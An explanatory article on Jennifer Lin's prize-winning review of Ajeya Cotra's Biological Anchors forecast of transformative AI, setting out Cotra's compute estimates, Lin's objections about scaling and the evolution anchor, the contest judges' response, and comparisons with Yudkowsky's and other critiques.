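# Jennifer Lin's review of the Biological Anchors report: its reception and its place among the critiques

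## What did the Biological Anchors report claim, and what did Lin object to?

Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, is a method of forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform society. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a four-part draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such software, using reference points from biology, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

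Cotra marked the draft as a work in progress and asked readers not to circulate its charts widely, but it became a standard reference. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so the foundation's view of when transformative AI would arrive had practical consequences. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey in which the report ranked second among sources people relied on for AI timelines, behind "inside view". In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called it the most informative forecast he knew, though he counted its many uncertain assumptions against it. He later defended the anchors as bounds on the arrival date.

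Jennifer Lin wrote a critical review of the report in April 2022. The review later won $20,000 in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy belongs to. Lin doubted that the algorithms of 2020 would become transformative just by being scaled up. She also doubted that evolutionary history gives a usable upper limit on the computation required.

### How Cotra built the forecast

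The method treats computation as the main bottleneck to progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this replaces a vague question about dates with one about a measurable quantity. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. Estimates in this field differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

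Cotra began by supposing that researchers had only the algorithms of 2020. How many FLOP would they need to train a transformative model? For her central estimates she multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed ten times as much for her model, to allow for designs cruder than the brain's. H is the horizon length, which is roughly how many seconds of experience pass before feedback shows whether a change to the model was an improvement. K·P^α is the number of these H-second stretches that training takes. It grows with P, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). Cotra centred her estimate of P on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She took α to be around 0.8 from the behaviour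 of existing networks, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

Lin was most troubled by H, the horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets its feedback at once, but one that has to learn how to pick up a new skill over several months may not. Going from a horizon of one second to one year multiplies the total compute by about 30 million, so Cotra's median estimates range from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38.

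She therefore split this family into three and added three estimates of other kinds. Each of the six is an anchor, a biological quantity used to estimate how much compute training would take, and she gave each one a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
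| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Data needs follow the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed, 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
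| None of the six is enough | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, Cotra gave no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount of computation used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She also reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that the remaining distribution still spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

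Lin's critique applies most to the last row of the table. Cotra wrote that a figure nearer 25% would be defensible there, and that she did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. She assumed in the calculation that TAI does not arrive this century if none of the anchors is enough.

To turn FLOP into dates she needed three trends:

- **Algorithms.** In image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to two or three years for TAI, since researchers had worked directly on making image recognition cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later returned to this rate, which proved too slow.
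- **Chip prices.** She assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- **Spending.** She had the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, with the sum doubling every two years until it nears 1% of a leading economy's GDP.

Matthew Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra, by her own account, had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on these trends.

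Some rough arithmetic shows how they produce a date. On Cotra's assumptions, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. By 2050 a dollar buys a thousand times as much and spending has grown a few hundredfold, which gives roughly 10^32 FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by three or four orders of magnitude, so a training run in 2050 is equivalent to perhaps 10^35 or 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is around the middle of the neural network estimates. The three anchors that require the least compute carry 35% of the weight and the medium horizon another 30%, so the median of the whole distribution falls in the same region.

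According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Cotra's full calculation gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% or so includes the 10% for "none of the six" and cases where an expensive anchor is right but nobody can pay for it before the century ends.

All of this depends on a premise that Cotra stated openly. She thought it likely that researchers could "train a transformative model within a few years of trying" if they used 2020 architectures, an amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution, and as much training data as they liked. She wrote that her model would not be useful to anyone who gave this a small probability. Lin's review largely examines that premise.

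### The evolution anchor

Natural selection produced human intelligence once, starting from very simple animals. If engineers can search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did, the computation that evolution used should be enough for them. Ahuja and Schmidt call this amount a soft upper bound, meaning that it would probably be enough and that the true requirement is probably lower.

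Cotra calculated it in two steps. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any moment she looked at nematodes, tiny worms of which somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at once. A nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second on her estimate, and she took 10^21 such animals as the average population of our ancestors. Hence

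10^16 seconds × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^21 animals = 10^41 FLOP.

Nematodes dominate the sum because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second come to 7 × 10^24, a little less than the nematodes' 10^25.

Cotra wrote that she had not looked into these inputs very thoroughly, but she had a fair argument that the total errs on the high side. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animal nervous systems perform in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures with neurons. Engineers could also avoid some of evolution's waste by keeping populations small and by rewarding the behaviour they want more cleanly than survival in the wild does. She therefore thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough.

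However, she added in a parenthesis the condition that researchers would have "access to the requisite data and environments". The 10^41 figure counts only what happens inside nervous systems.

### Whether the algorithms of 2020 can scale

Lin first objected that current algorithms might not reach transformative AI however much computation they receive. Her technical argument concerns feedforward networks, the simplest kind of neural network, which have no loops or memory and pass an input through a stack of layers once to produce an answer.

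According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Cotra mentions the theorem in the last part of her report as one of the reasons to expect deep learning to scale. Lin thought it was weak evidence, because it guarantees that suitable parameters exist but doesn't establish whether training will find them or how much data that would take.

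To describe what training does find, Lin turned to a theory by the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, developed with the mathematician Boris Hanin in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts 2021) introduced the approach, which applies the methods of theoretical physics to machine learning. A network may have billions of components, but the quirks of single components tend to average out in such a large sum, which leaves some hope of a simple description of the whole.

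In outline, the description goes as follows. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for an input x when its parameters have the values θ. In a very wide network, training moves each parameter only slightly from its random starting value θ₀. A first-order approximation is then a good one:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) × ∂f/∂θᵢ, with the derivatives taken at θ₀.

Each derivative depends on the input but stays the same throughout training, so it acts as a fixed feature of the input. Training only chooses the weight of each feature, which makes it linear regression (fitting a weighted sum to data) with one feature for every parameter. Networks of realistic width depart from this somewhat because their features change to suit the data, but the trained network still resembles a regression over a very large set of features.

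Regression can fit a wide range of functions but is quite limited in how it computes. Lin noted in a comment that it rules out using memory, for example. A child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length by repeating one step. A weighted sum of features that fits every example of two-digit addition has no such step, and its fit to those examples does not determine its output for three digits. Parameters that would get the longer sums right may well exist, as the theorem implies, but training on the short ones will not necessarily find them.

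The theory covers only plain feedforward networks. When a reader pressed her on this limit, Lin agreed that she had given no crisp argument against other architectures, such as recurrent networks, which have memory. She wanted to show that the approximation theorem is not positive evidence for TAI, and to give an example of how one might argue in a principled way that an architecture will not reach certain capabilities, if someone had an equally good theory of it.

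This result is modest and leaves much of Cotra's case unaffected. Her evidence that 2020 methods would scale was mainly empirical. Simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour, above all in language, and she thought the most obvious gap, the inability to learn new skills quickly, might exist only because models were still too small. She had in mind language models that were transformers, a different architecture from the one Lin analysed. As a transformer writes text, it also reads its own earlier words, which it can use as a memory. Lin showed that one theoretical reason for optimism was poor, but not that the systems companies were scaling up would fail.

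### What a rerun of evolution would need

Lin's second objection was that Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP may not be an upper limit on the compute needed, because no one knows how to imitate natural selection in the way it assumes. The anchor might seem to answer the first objection, since researchers could in principle use that approach if today's algorithms fail.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin listed at least three things that a rerun of evolution would require besides the computation inside animals' heads. The researchers would need an environment complex enough to stand in for the Earth over evolutionary time. They would need to connect the evolving brains to that environment by simulating the relevant parts of bodies, such as sense organs and limbs, so that the environment could select among the brains. They would also need an architecture search space, which is a defined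 set of possible brain designs to search, and it would have to include a design that works.

Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not regard the environment as a technological bottleneck. She thought running it could take up a significant share of the total cost, but did not say how much. Ahuja and Schmidt, who wrote their draft during a two-month mentorship project in 2023, found the argument sound overall but too unspecific to put a number on. They tried to work out how detailed a simulated world would have to be, and gave up after about 15 hours. They also saw a problem in principle. Simulating everything is absurdly expensive, but once researchers choose which parts of the Earth to leave out, their estimate depends on a guess about what intelligence requires. The anchor then loses its main attraction, which was that it rested on what evolution did.

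The more serious objection concerns the search space. Lin wrote that evolution's range of architectures seemed to her much larger than that of 2020 algorithms, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". She gave several examples. Brains have a more complicated pattern of connections, with signals running both forward and back, and some theories of intelligence make the interplay between these signals central. The rule by which a brain's state changes from one moment to the next also looks more complicated than a neural network's. A brain's architecture changes over an animal's life, whereas a network's designers fix its architecture at the start. In her view, research on automated neural network design had not thoroughly explored connection patterns like the brain's.

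She proposed calculating the anchor differently, by defining a space that contains the brains evolution produced, measuring its size, and working out how much computation various search algorithms would need to find a general intelligence in it. Trying every design in turn would give a loose upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that testing one design takes 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for a human lifetime. Then 10^41 FLOP allows 10^17 tests, enough to exhaust a space defined by 56 yes-or-no choices. A brain surely involves many more choices than that. Evolution succeeded because it did not search blindly and because its space had a helpful structure, in which small changes to a working animal often gave another working animal. Researchers would have to reproduce that structure without knowing what it was. Their space would have to be wide enough to include the right design but narrow enough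 to search with 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra had recognized a similar problem with the genome anchor. She wrote that even if researchers found a compact space containing a transformative program, there was very little evidence that current methods could search it effectively. For the evolution anchor, she relied on its size. Its budget of 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020, and she doubted that even experts could say with confidence what such a large training run would fail to do. That is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure the run would fail, but it gives much less support for 90% confidence that it would succeed. Lin's objection seems to identify a real gap here, since more computation does not help if the space being searched doesn't contain a transformative program.

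If neither route works, TAI will require a new idea. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Lin expected TAI to come from a "paradigm that's more efficient than deep learning", and that she could imagine the relevant breakthroughs taking far more than 30 years. She was describing what she found conceivable and gave no estimate to support it. Cotra modelled algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the computation required, with no term for the time needed to invent a different kind of algorithm. Her calculation can account for that time only through the 10% she set aside for "none of the six".

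Lin made the same point more generally in a comment on *A review of the Bio-Anchors report*, the post where she shared her review. People in that discussion used "special sauce" to mean whatever the brain has, or TAI needs, that current algorithms lack. Lin wrote that uncertainty about the amount of special sauce may dominate the debate over timelines as long as that amount is a free parameter, and that people who think the amount is large may be "basically unmoved" by the calculation. By contrast, Cotra told AXRP that the uncertainty outside her model was considerable but probably smaller than the uncertainty within it.

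The forecast is sensitive to the choice. With everything else in Cotra's model unchanged, raising the probability that none of the anchors is enough from 10% to 25%, the figure she called defensible, lowers the chance of TAI by 2052 from 50% to about 42%. Raising it to 50%, the level she could not see anyone defending, lowers that chance to about 28%. The chance by 2100 is then only about 44%, so the median date falls after 2100.

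## How did the contest judges and other readers respond?

Lin wrote her review in April 2022, before the rules were published for the contest in which it won a prize. On 25 March, Lizka, finm and jtm had said in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022) that they wanted to run a contest for critical writing about effective altruism. The same three people published the rules on 1 June under their full names, in *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022). They asked for criticism and for "red teaming", which means looking for the strongest reasonable case against an idea, whatever one thinks of it. They accepted work from 25 March onwards, so Lin's review was eligible. Entries closed on 1 September, and the judges named the winners that autumn.

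Lin had planned to share the review more widely after finishing a companion piece on the neural network theory that the review relies on. A reader commenting on the winners' announcement called the review "incredible" and asked whether she had posted it anywhere for discussion. Soon afterwards she posted it on LessWrong, a site where people debate AI risk at length, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work.

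There seems to be no evidence that Open Philanthropy commissioned the review, though its original title, *Biological Anchors external review*, might suggest so. Lin describes it in *A review of the Bio-Anchors report* as a review she wrote, and the judges don't mention a commission. Its eligibility for the contest doesn't settle the question, because the rules also allowed work that somebody had already funded. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, Zachary Robinson, was on the judging panel. Under the rules, judges were to step aside if a conflict of interest would prevent a fair evaluation.

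The contest drew 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Lin won one of the three top prizes, worth $20,000. Lukas Gloor won another $20,000 for an essay on population ethics, and Alex Bates won $25,000 for a pair of entries about the charity evaluator GiveWell. Seven runners-up got $5,000 each and twenty honourable mentions got $1,000 each. These sums add up to $120,000, so nobody won the separate $100,000 that Vaintrob and colleagues had offered for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement.

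### The judges' assessment

The judges considered Lin's topic important because much planning in effective altruism depends on when transformative AI will arrive. They thought her objections were central to the Biological Anchors report rather than nitpicks. They wrote that if the forecasts were misleading, "this may well be why". They also liked her clear writing on a difficult subject, her openness about her uncertainty and confusion, and her suggestions for further research.

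The judges complained that the review gave little help to people who have to form a view of timelines anyway. Lin had concentrated on which of Cotra's arguments could be made explicit and strong. The judges wanted more on how to estimate what those arguments left open, such as the chance that small extensions of current architectures would scale, or that the first few attempts at an evolutionary search would include something that works.

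This seems a fair complaint. A foundation deciding whether to spend its money on AI safety now or later has to act on some probability, even if nobody can defend one rigorously. Knowing that the argument for 90% confidence in the evolution anchor has a gap doesn't help the foundation decide whether to use 80% or 30% instead. Ahuja and Schmidt had the same difficulty when they surveyed critiques of the anchor, and could record the effect of the missing search space Lin identified only as "Upwards; not quantified". But a reviewer can find a real error without knowing the right answer, and the contest rules allowed entrants just to point out where something was going wrong.

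At least one judge changed their mind to some extent. In a list of personal highlights, this judge praised Lin's arguments against both the neural network and evolution anchors, and said they had become "less convinced by the evolutionary anchor" as a prediction of TAI by 2100. The organisers' main criterion was how far an entry changed the reader's mind about something important, and a significant change in confidence counted. So the review met that criterion, at least for this reader. However, the judge gave no probabilities from before or after, and didn't report a similar change about the neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight in Cotra's forecast.

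Another judge, who read 170 of the entries, put Lin's review among the best for improving effective altruism and gave no explanation beyond the word "obviously".

### How much weight the prize can bear

Every entry received at least two votes from the panel, and the winners of top and second prizes received at least four. The panel had about 14 members by the end, so Lin's prize may rest on the opinions of a minority. Two judges supplied more than a quarter of all scores. The organisers said that not all panellists had read every winning piece, that the panel never resolved some disagreements, and that a prize did not mean they thought a critique entirely correct.

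It is also unclear how closely anyone checked Lin's technical argument. The judges said they tried to consult experts when a subject was beyond them, but they quoted an outside expert only on the GiveWell entries, not on Lin's. Two members of the original panel were doctoral students in AI, so the panel had some relevant knowledge. Still, the published assessment discusses whether her questions mattered and says almost nothing about whether her use of neural network theory was sound. The judges' summary also misreports her question as whether "2022 architectures" would scale, when she had asked about the algorithms of 2020.

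In his contest entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the organisers welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics, and mostly of its strategy, "but only within the framework". He listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement took for granted, from utilitarianism to the value of winning converts. He particularly disliked the criterion that entries should be "constructive and action-relevant". He wrote that an organisation that wants to hear about problems only from people who have solutions will leave many of its errors uncorrected.

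The judges gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention, though many of them disagreed with him. The judge who had become less convinced by the evolution anchor basically agreed. Another reader later counted only four of the 31 winners as criticism of effective altruism itself.

The criticism became sharper after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran it, was a major donor to effective altruism, and the prize money came from the FTX Future Fund. An entry warning that his donations gave the movement a conflict of interest had won nothing. Mowshowitz also posted *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* on LessWrong, where he looked back on it as "largely a failed experiment" that hadn't changed minds. A reader disagreed and called it prophetic, complaining that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays with "incremental suggestions on heavily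 trodden topics".

Lin's review is the sort of entry Mowshowitz expected the contest to favour. Lin accepts that forecasting TAI is worthwhile and asks whether one influential forecast holds up. But "incremental" describes her review poorly, because she attacked the premise underlying the whole forecast. The judges also recognised pointed criticism of Open Philanthropy. One runner-up argued that $200 million of its grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants in global health. The prize is decent evidence that several thoughtful readers found Lin's questions important, but much weaker evidence that her answers are right.

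### Charles's objections

The longest set of objections came from a reader named Charles, who commented under the winners' announcement. He praised Lin's explanation of the anchors but thought her later ideas were closer to intuitions and argued too briefly to persuade. Some of his points were good, though he admitted that he hadn't read the relevant papers and knew nothing about machine learning.

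Charles objected that Lin's technical section covered only feedforward networks. Recurrent networks are far better at tasks such as generating text, and they were already a basic tool in 2022. Lin conceded the point and said her aim had been narrower. She hoped someone would work out a comparable theory for other architectures, and said she would like to think more about it herself.

Charles then pressed Lin on the feedforward case. He accepted that a network trained only on sums below 100 will not learn to add 99 and 1, but he didn't see why this should rule out important capabilities in general, or why a cleverer training strategy couldn't get around the problem. Lin had written that such networks search roughly the space of linear models "with all possible features". That sounded enormously powerful to Charles, and he asked what it left out.

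Lin replied with her point about memory and promised a fuller explanation in her companion piece. The lack of memory is a real restriction, but she didn't show that it matters for TAI. A feedforward network can be one component of a larger system that stores intermediate results elsewhere and reads them back. To conclude from the network's lack of memory that these methods will not become transformative, Lin would have needed an argument about the whole system, and she agreed that she didn't have one.

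Charles's other main objection was to her treatment of evolution. He said nobody would simulate physical brains in a physical environment, because evolving abstract digital entities would be far faster. Natural selection rarely favours intelligence, so researchers would leave out most of nature, force mutations and construct challenges that reward the abilities they want. He also saw no reason to expect the first dangerous or commercially useful AI to resemble a brain. He thought it backwards to demand a specification of a working design before believing the forecast, since by the time anyone could write one, somebody would be running it. He compared this to refusing to prepare for an epidemic until one had arrived.

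Lin replied that she had no ready technical answer and would return to the objection the following week. Charles told her she didn't need to, because he thought they had a larger disagreement about premises. The exchange ended without an answer to the objection.

Cotra used the evolution anchor only as a soft upper bound and was not predicting that anyone would rerun evolution. Charles assumed that researchers would know which parts of nature to leave out, and Lin's own argument partly answers him. If researchers replace nature with a simpler world and simpler creatures, they save a great deal of computation, but they also lose the assurance that the process works, because they have changed the only process known to have produced human intelligence.

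He was right, however, that a search needs to find only one working design, which need not be the brain's. Lin suggested measuring a space of designs that includes evolved brains. If there are many other routes to TAI, the difficulty of searching that space is weak evidence of how hard the easiest route would be. Her argument weakens the case that 10^41 FLOP is enough without showing that it is too little. How likely one thinks the easier routes are depends on a prior judgement, and the discussion on LessWrong soon centred on that judgement.

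### The disagreement about special sauce

The LessWrong post of *A review of the Bio-Anchors report* has four comments, one of them by Lin, and the Alignment Forum copy has one. One commenter called the critique well written and important, but said they disagreed with it and weren't sure how to respond.

The commenter described a possibility in which the brain has some special sauce, an architecture outside the space of current algorithms, that researchers could not find by imitating evolution either. Their search space would probably be too narrow to include it, or so broad that even 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times the evolution anchor, would not be enough. In the commenter's words, Lin was saying that this "feels like 50% likely to me", while Cotra gave it 10%. The commenter thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI progress and what is known about the brain. The commenter concluded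 that the dispute came down to "different intuitions/priors", and asked Lin whether she agreed.

Lin accepted the commenter's description without defending 50% in particular; the figures were the commenter's paraphrase of each side. She called the rest of her post an attempt at "preliminary intuition pumps" for thinking the amount of special sauce was fairly large, and said there were probably better arguments. She thought uncertainty about this amount might dominate the debate over timelines, and she wanted to see more work on estimating it.

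A simple calculation shows why it might. The following numbers are only an illustration and come from neither Lin nor Cotra. Let s be the probability that TAI needs special sauce. Suppose that there is a 55% chance of TAI by some date if it does not, and a 10% chance if it does, because somebody might discover the missing ingredient in time. Then

chance of TAI by that date = 0.55 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s.

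| Probability that TAI needs special sauce | Contribution from current methods | Contribution from a new discovery | Chance of TAI by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the commenter's upper figure) | 52.3% | 0.5% | about 53% |
| 10% (attributed to Cotra) | 49.5% | 1.0% | about 51% |
| 50% (attributed to Lin) | 27.5% | 5.0% | about 33% |

The commenter's estimate for special sauce differs from Cotra's by a factor of two, but their forecasts differ by only about two percentage points. Replacing Cotra's figure with Lin's lowers the forecast by 18 points.

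The formula also shows how much improvements to the rest of the model should change a person's forecast. If new research on chip prices or the brain raised the 55% to 70%, someone with s at 5% would raise their forecast by about 14 points, someone at 50% by 7.5, and someone at 90% by only 1.5. Lin's remark that people who expect a lot of special sauce may be "basically unmoved" by Cotra's calculation therefore fits someone near 90% much better than someone at 50%, whose forecast should still move by half of any change.

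The 10% chance of discovering the ingredient in time is as much a guess as s. Cotra's model in effect sets it to zero for this century. If it were 40%, the forecasts for s = 5% and s = 50% would be about 54% and 48%, and the disagreement would nearly disappear. So people need to estimate both whether an idea is missing and how long it would take to find. Lin's phrase "amount of special sauce" arguably covers both, since a small gap in current methods might take two years to fill and a large one several decades. Neither she nor the commenter gave a numerical estimate of that delay in their exchange.

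The commenter's appeal to the history of AI suggests one way to make the prior less arbitrary. Someone who thinks current algorithms lack an essential ingredient should expect them to stall at some point as companies scale them up, while someone who gives that a 5% chance should expect them to keep improving. Lin said she would try to write more about this, and the commenter said they would be interested to read it.

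## How does Lin's critique compare with Yudkowsky's and others, and does Karnofsky's defence answer it?

People who doubt that current methods can produce TAI may still expect it soon. Four months before Lin wrote her review, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped found the field of AI safety, attacked Biological Anchors on partly similar grounds, but concluded that AI would probably arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. His December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is written as an imaginary conversation between himself, earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

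### Yudkowsky's case against biological forecasts

Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a human mind. He thinks its arrival depends on how much computation people can afford, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Let A(t) be the computation affordable in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computation that people with knowledge K would need. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

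A(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Because A rises while R falls, the two should eventually cross. Forecasters can plot A, but they have no good measure of K, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about R. Cotra in effect estimated R given what was known in 2020, but Yudkowsky denies that R can be estimated from biology at any level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow. One explanation is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to train it, which Cotra includes. Yudkowsky replies that nobody in 1988 had much reason to think training would require the most computation,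 since programmers simply wrote a chess program and ran it. He expects another change of method to make Cotra's quantities as irrelevant as Moravec's.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that the comparison sounds more plausible for computation only because people know so little about how a brain or a future AGI computes. He also considers the total computation used by evolution irrelevant, because researchers who invent programs use computation so differently from natural selection.

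Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation has that kind of record. This seems a good answer to Yudkowsky's analogy, but it shows only that adding computation has tended to help, not that the brain's total is the right amount.

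Yudkowsky is more persuasive on algorithmic progress. If the computation required halves every two or three years, as Cotra assumed, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Methods from 2006, given 50 times the computation, should then match any AI from 2021, which he finds absurd. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because researchers had no standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more computation.

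Evidence from chess partly supports him. Astral Codex Ten quotes a comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by this measure hardware mattered more. But the algorithms of 1995 basically cannot reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware. Cotra's steady halving rate leaves out the wait for algorithms that can reach a new standard, the delay Lin worried about.

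Yudkowsky also makes fun of Cotra's date using Platt's Law, a joke named after Charles Platt that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead, and Yudkowsky suggested that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had allowed her model to produce a figure that people find reasonable. Matthew Barnett checked the law against past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the law looks good by eye but fits a regression line poorly. When Barnett left out predicted dates after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

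The law is at most a reason to suspect bias. Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, some pushing the date earlier and others later, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. So users can shift the answer by a decade or so, but they can't get whatever date they want from the model.

### How one premise leads to opposite forecasts

Lin and Yudkowsky both deny that anyone knows the algorithms of 2020 would become transformative with enough computation. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He rejects biological comparisons altogether, whereas Lin looked for specific gaps in Cotra's argument and suggested how to fix one.

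Their forecasts differ because the premise leaves the date open. Let M be the year when somebody can afford to build TAI with current methods, and N the year when somebody can build it in some new way. TAI arrives in whichever year comes first:

date of TAI = min(M, N).

Suppose current methods would succeed in year M and a new method in year N, and M is 2052. If N is 2040, the new method brings the date forward to 2040, and if N is 2090, it makes no difference. So if current methods work, new ideas can bring the date forward but can't delay it. If current methods never work, the date is N, which could be 2040 or 2090. Yudkowsky's argument requires N to be early, but Lin thinks it could be late.

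In the essay, the imaginary Open Philanthropy presses Yudkowsky on this, arguing that either the report gives an upper bound, which better ideas will beat, or it gives no bound and may be too optimistic. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. He says the biological estimate is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and he thinks, based on his own view of AI, that Cotra's dates are too late.

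The first of these claims is close to Lin's position. He supports the second by arguing that researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route and that knowledge accumulates. He pictures the computation needed for AGI as falling from the amount used by all of evolution towards the amount needed to run one brain. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, has already lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and he thinks three decades is long enough for further large reductions. He admits that he regards this as a clever argument for people who insist on biological anchors.

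The argument is not strong, because we can't infer from a method's falling cost how far the cost still has to fall, or whether the method will work at all. Astral Codex Ten adds that Moravec erred by expecting AI too soon, and that the next paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec imagined. Lin's argument has a similar problem in the other direction. A brain's design may be much more complicated than a neural network's, but we can't tell from this how many years researchers will take to find a good enough substitute.

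Ahuja and Schmidt reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 survey. Readers who think the algorithms of 2020 can scale to TAI should expect new paradigms to bring it sooner, while those who don't have little reason to rely on Cotra's dates.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, made an argument that weakens both critiques. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that much progress in software follows from progress in hardware, because more computation lets researchers run more experiments and makes algorithms that need a lot of it more attractive. If new paradigms tend to appear soon after the hardware they need, a forecast of computation is also partly a forecast of ideas. A long wait for new ideas after the hardware arrives would then be less likely, but so would a new idea arriving decades before cheap computation.

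### Other critiques

Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms that bear on the evolution anchor and recorded the direction and size of each one's effect where they could. Nuño Sempere, like Lin, objected that 10^41 FLOP leaves out the cost of simulating an environment. For comparison, he suggested the video game Minecraft, on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, on hardware capable of about 4 × 10^13. Running either for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41.

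That calculation assumes that 10^21 animals share a single world. If each animal needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environments would take about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the anchor. Both assumptions are extreme, but the gap between the resulting estimates shows why it is so hard to quantify Lin's remark that the environment could take a significant share of the compute.

Ege Erdil used the Earth's energy budget to estimate evolution's computation at 10^45 FLOP. He started from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, then reduced the result greatly because organisms are far less efficient than that limit allows and evolution used only part of the energy. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the energy efficiency of a human brain or body and got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This is decent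 support for her total, but it has no bearing on whether researchers could define a suitable search space.

Erdil also considered whether evolution was lucky on Earth. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if evolution failed on almost all similar planets, so a rerun might need many attempts. He thought the correction for this was at most six orders of magnitude. He also gave an argument for making no correction. The abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have developed within the last ten million years, but if evolution had needed several very unlikely steps, spread evenly over its history, the last of them should have come much earlier.

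Marius Hobbhahn's criticism points towards shorter timelines. He thought evolutionary algorithms were too inefficient to count for much, so he cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

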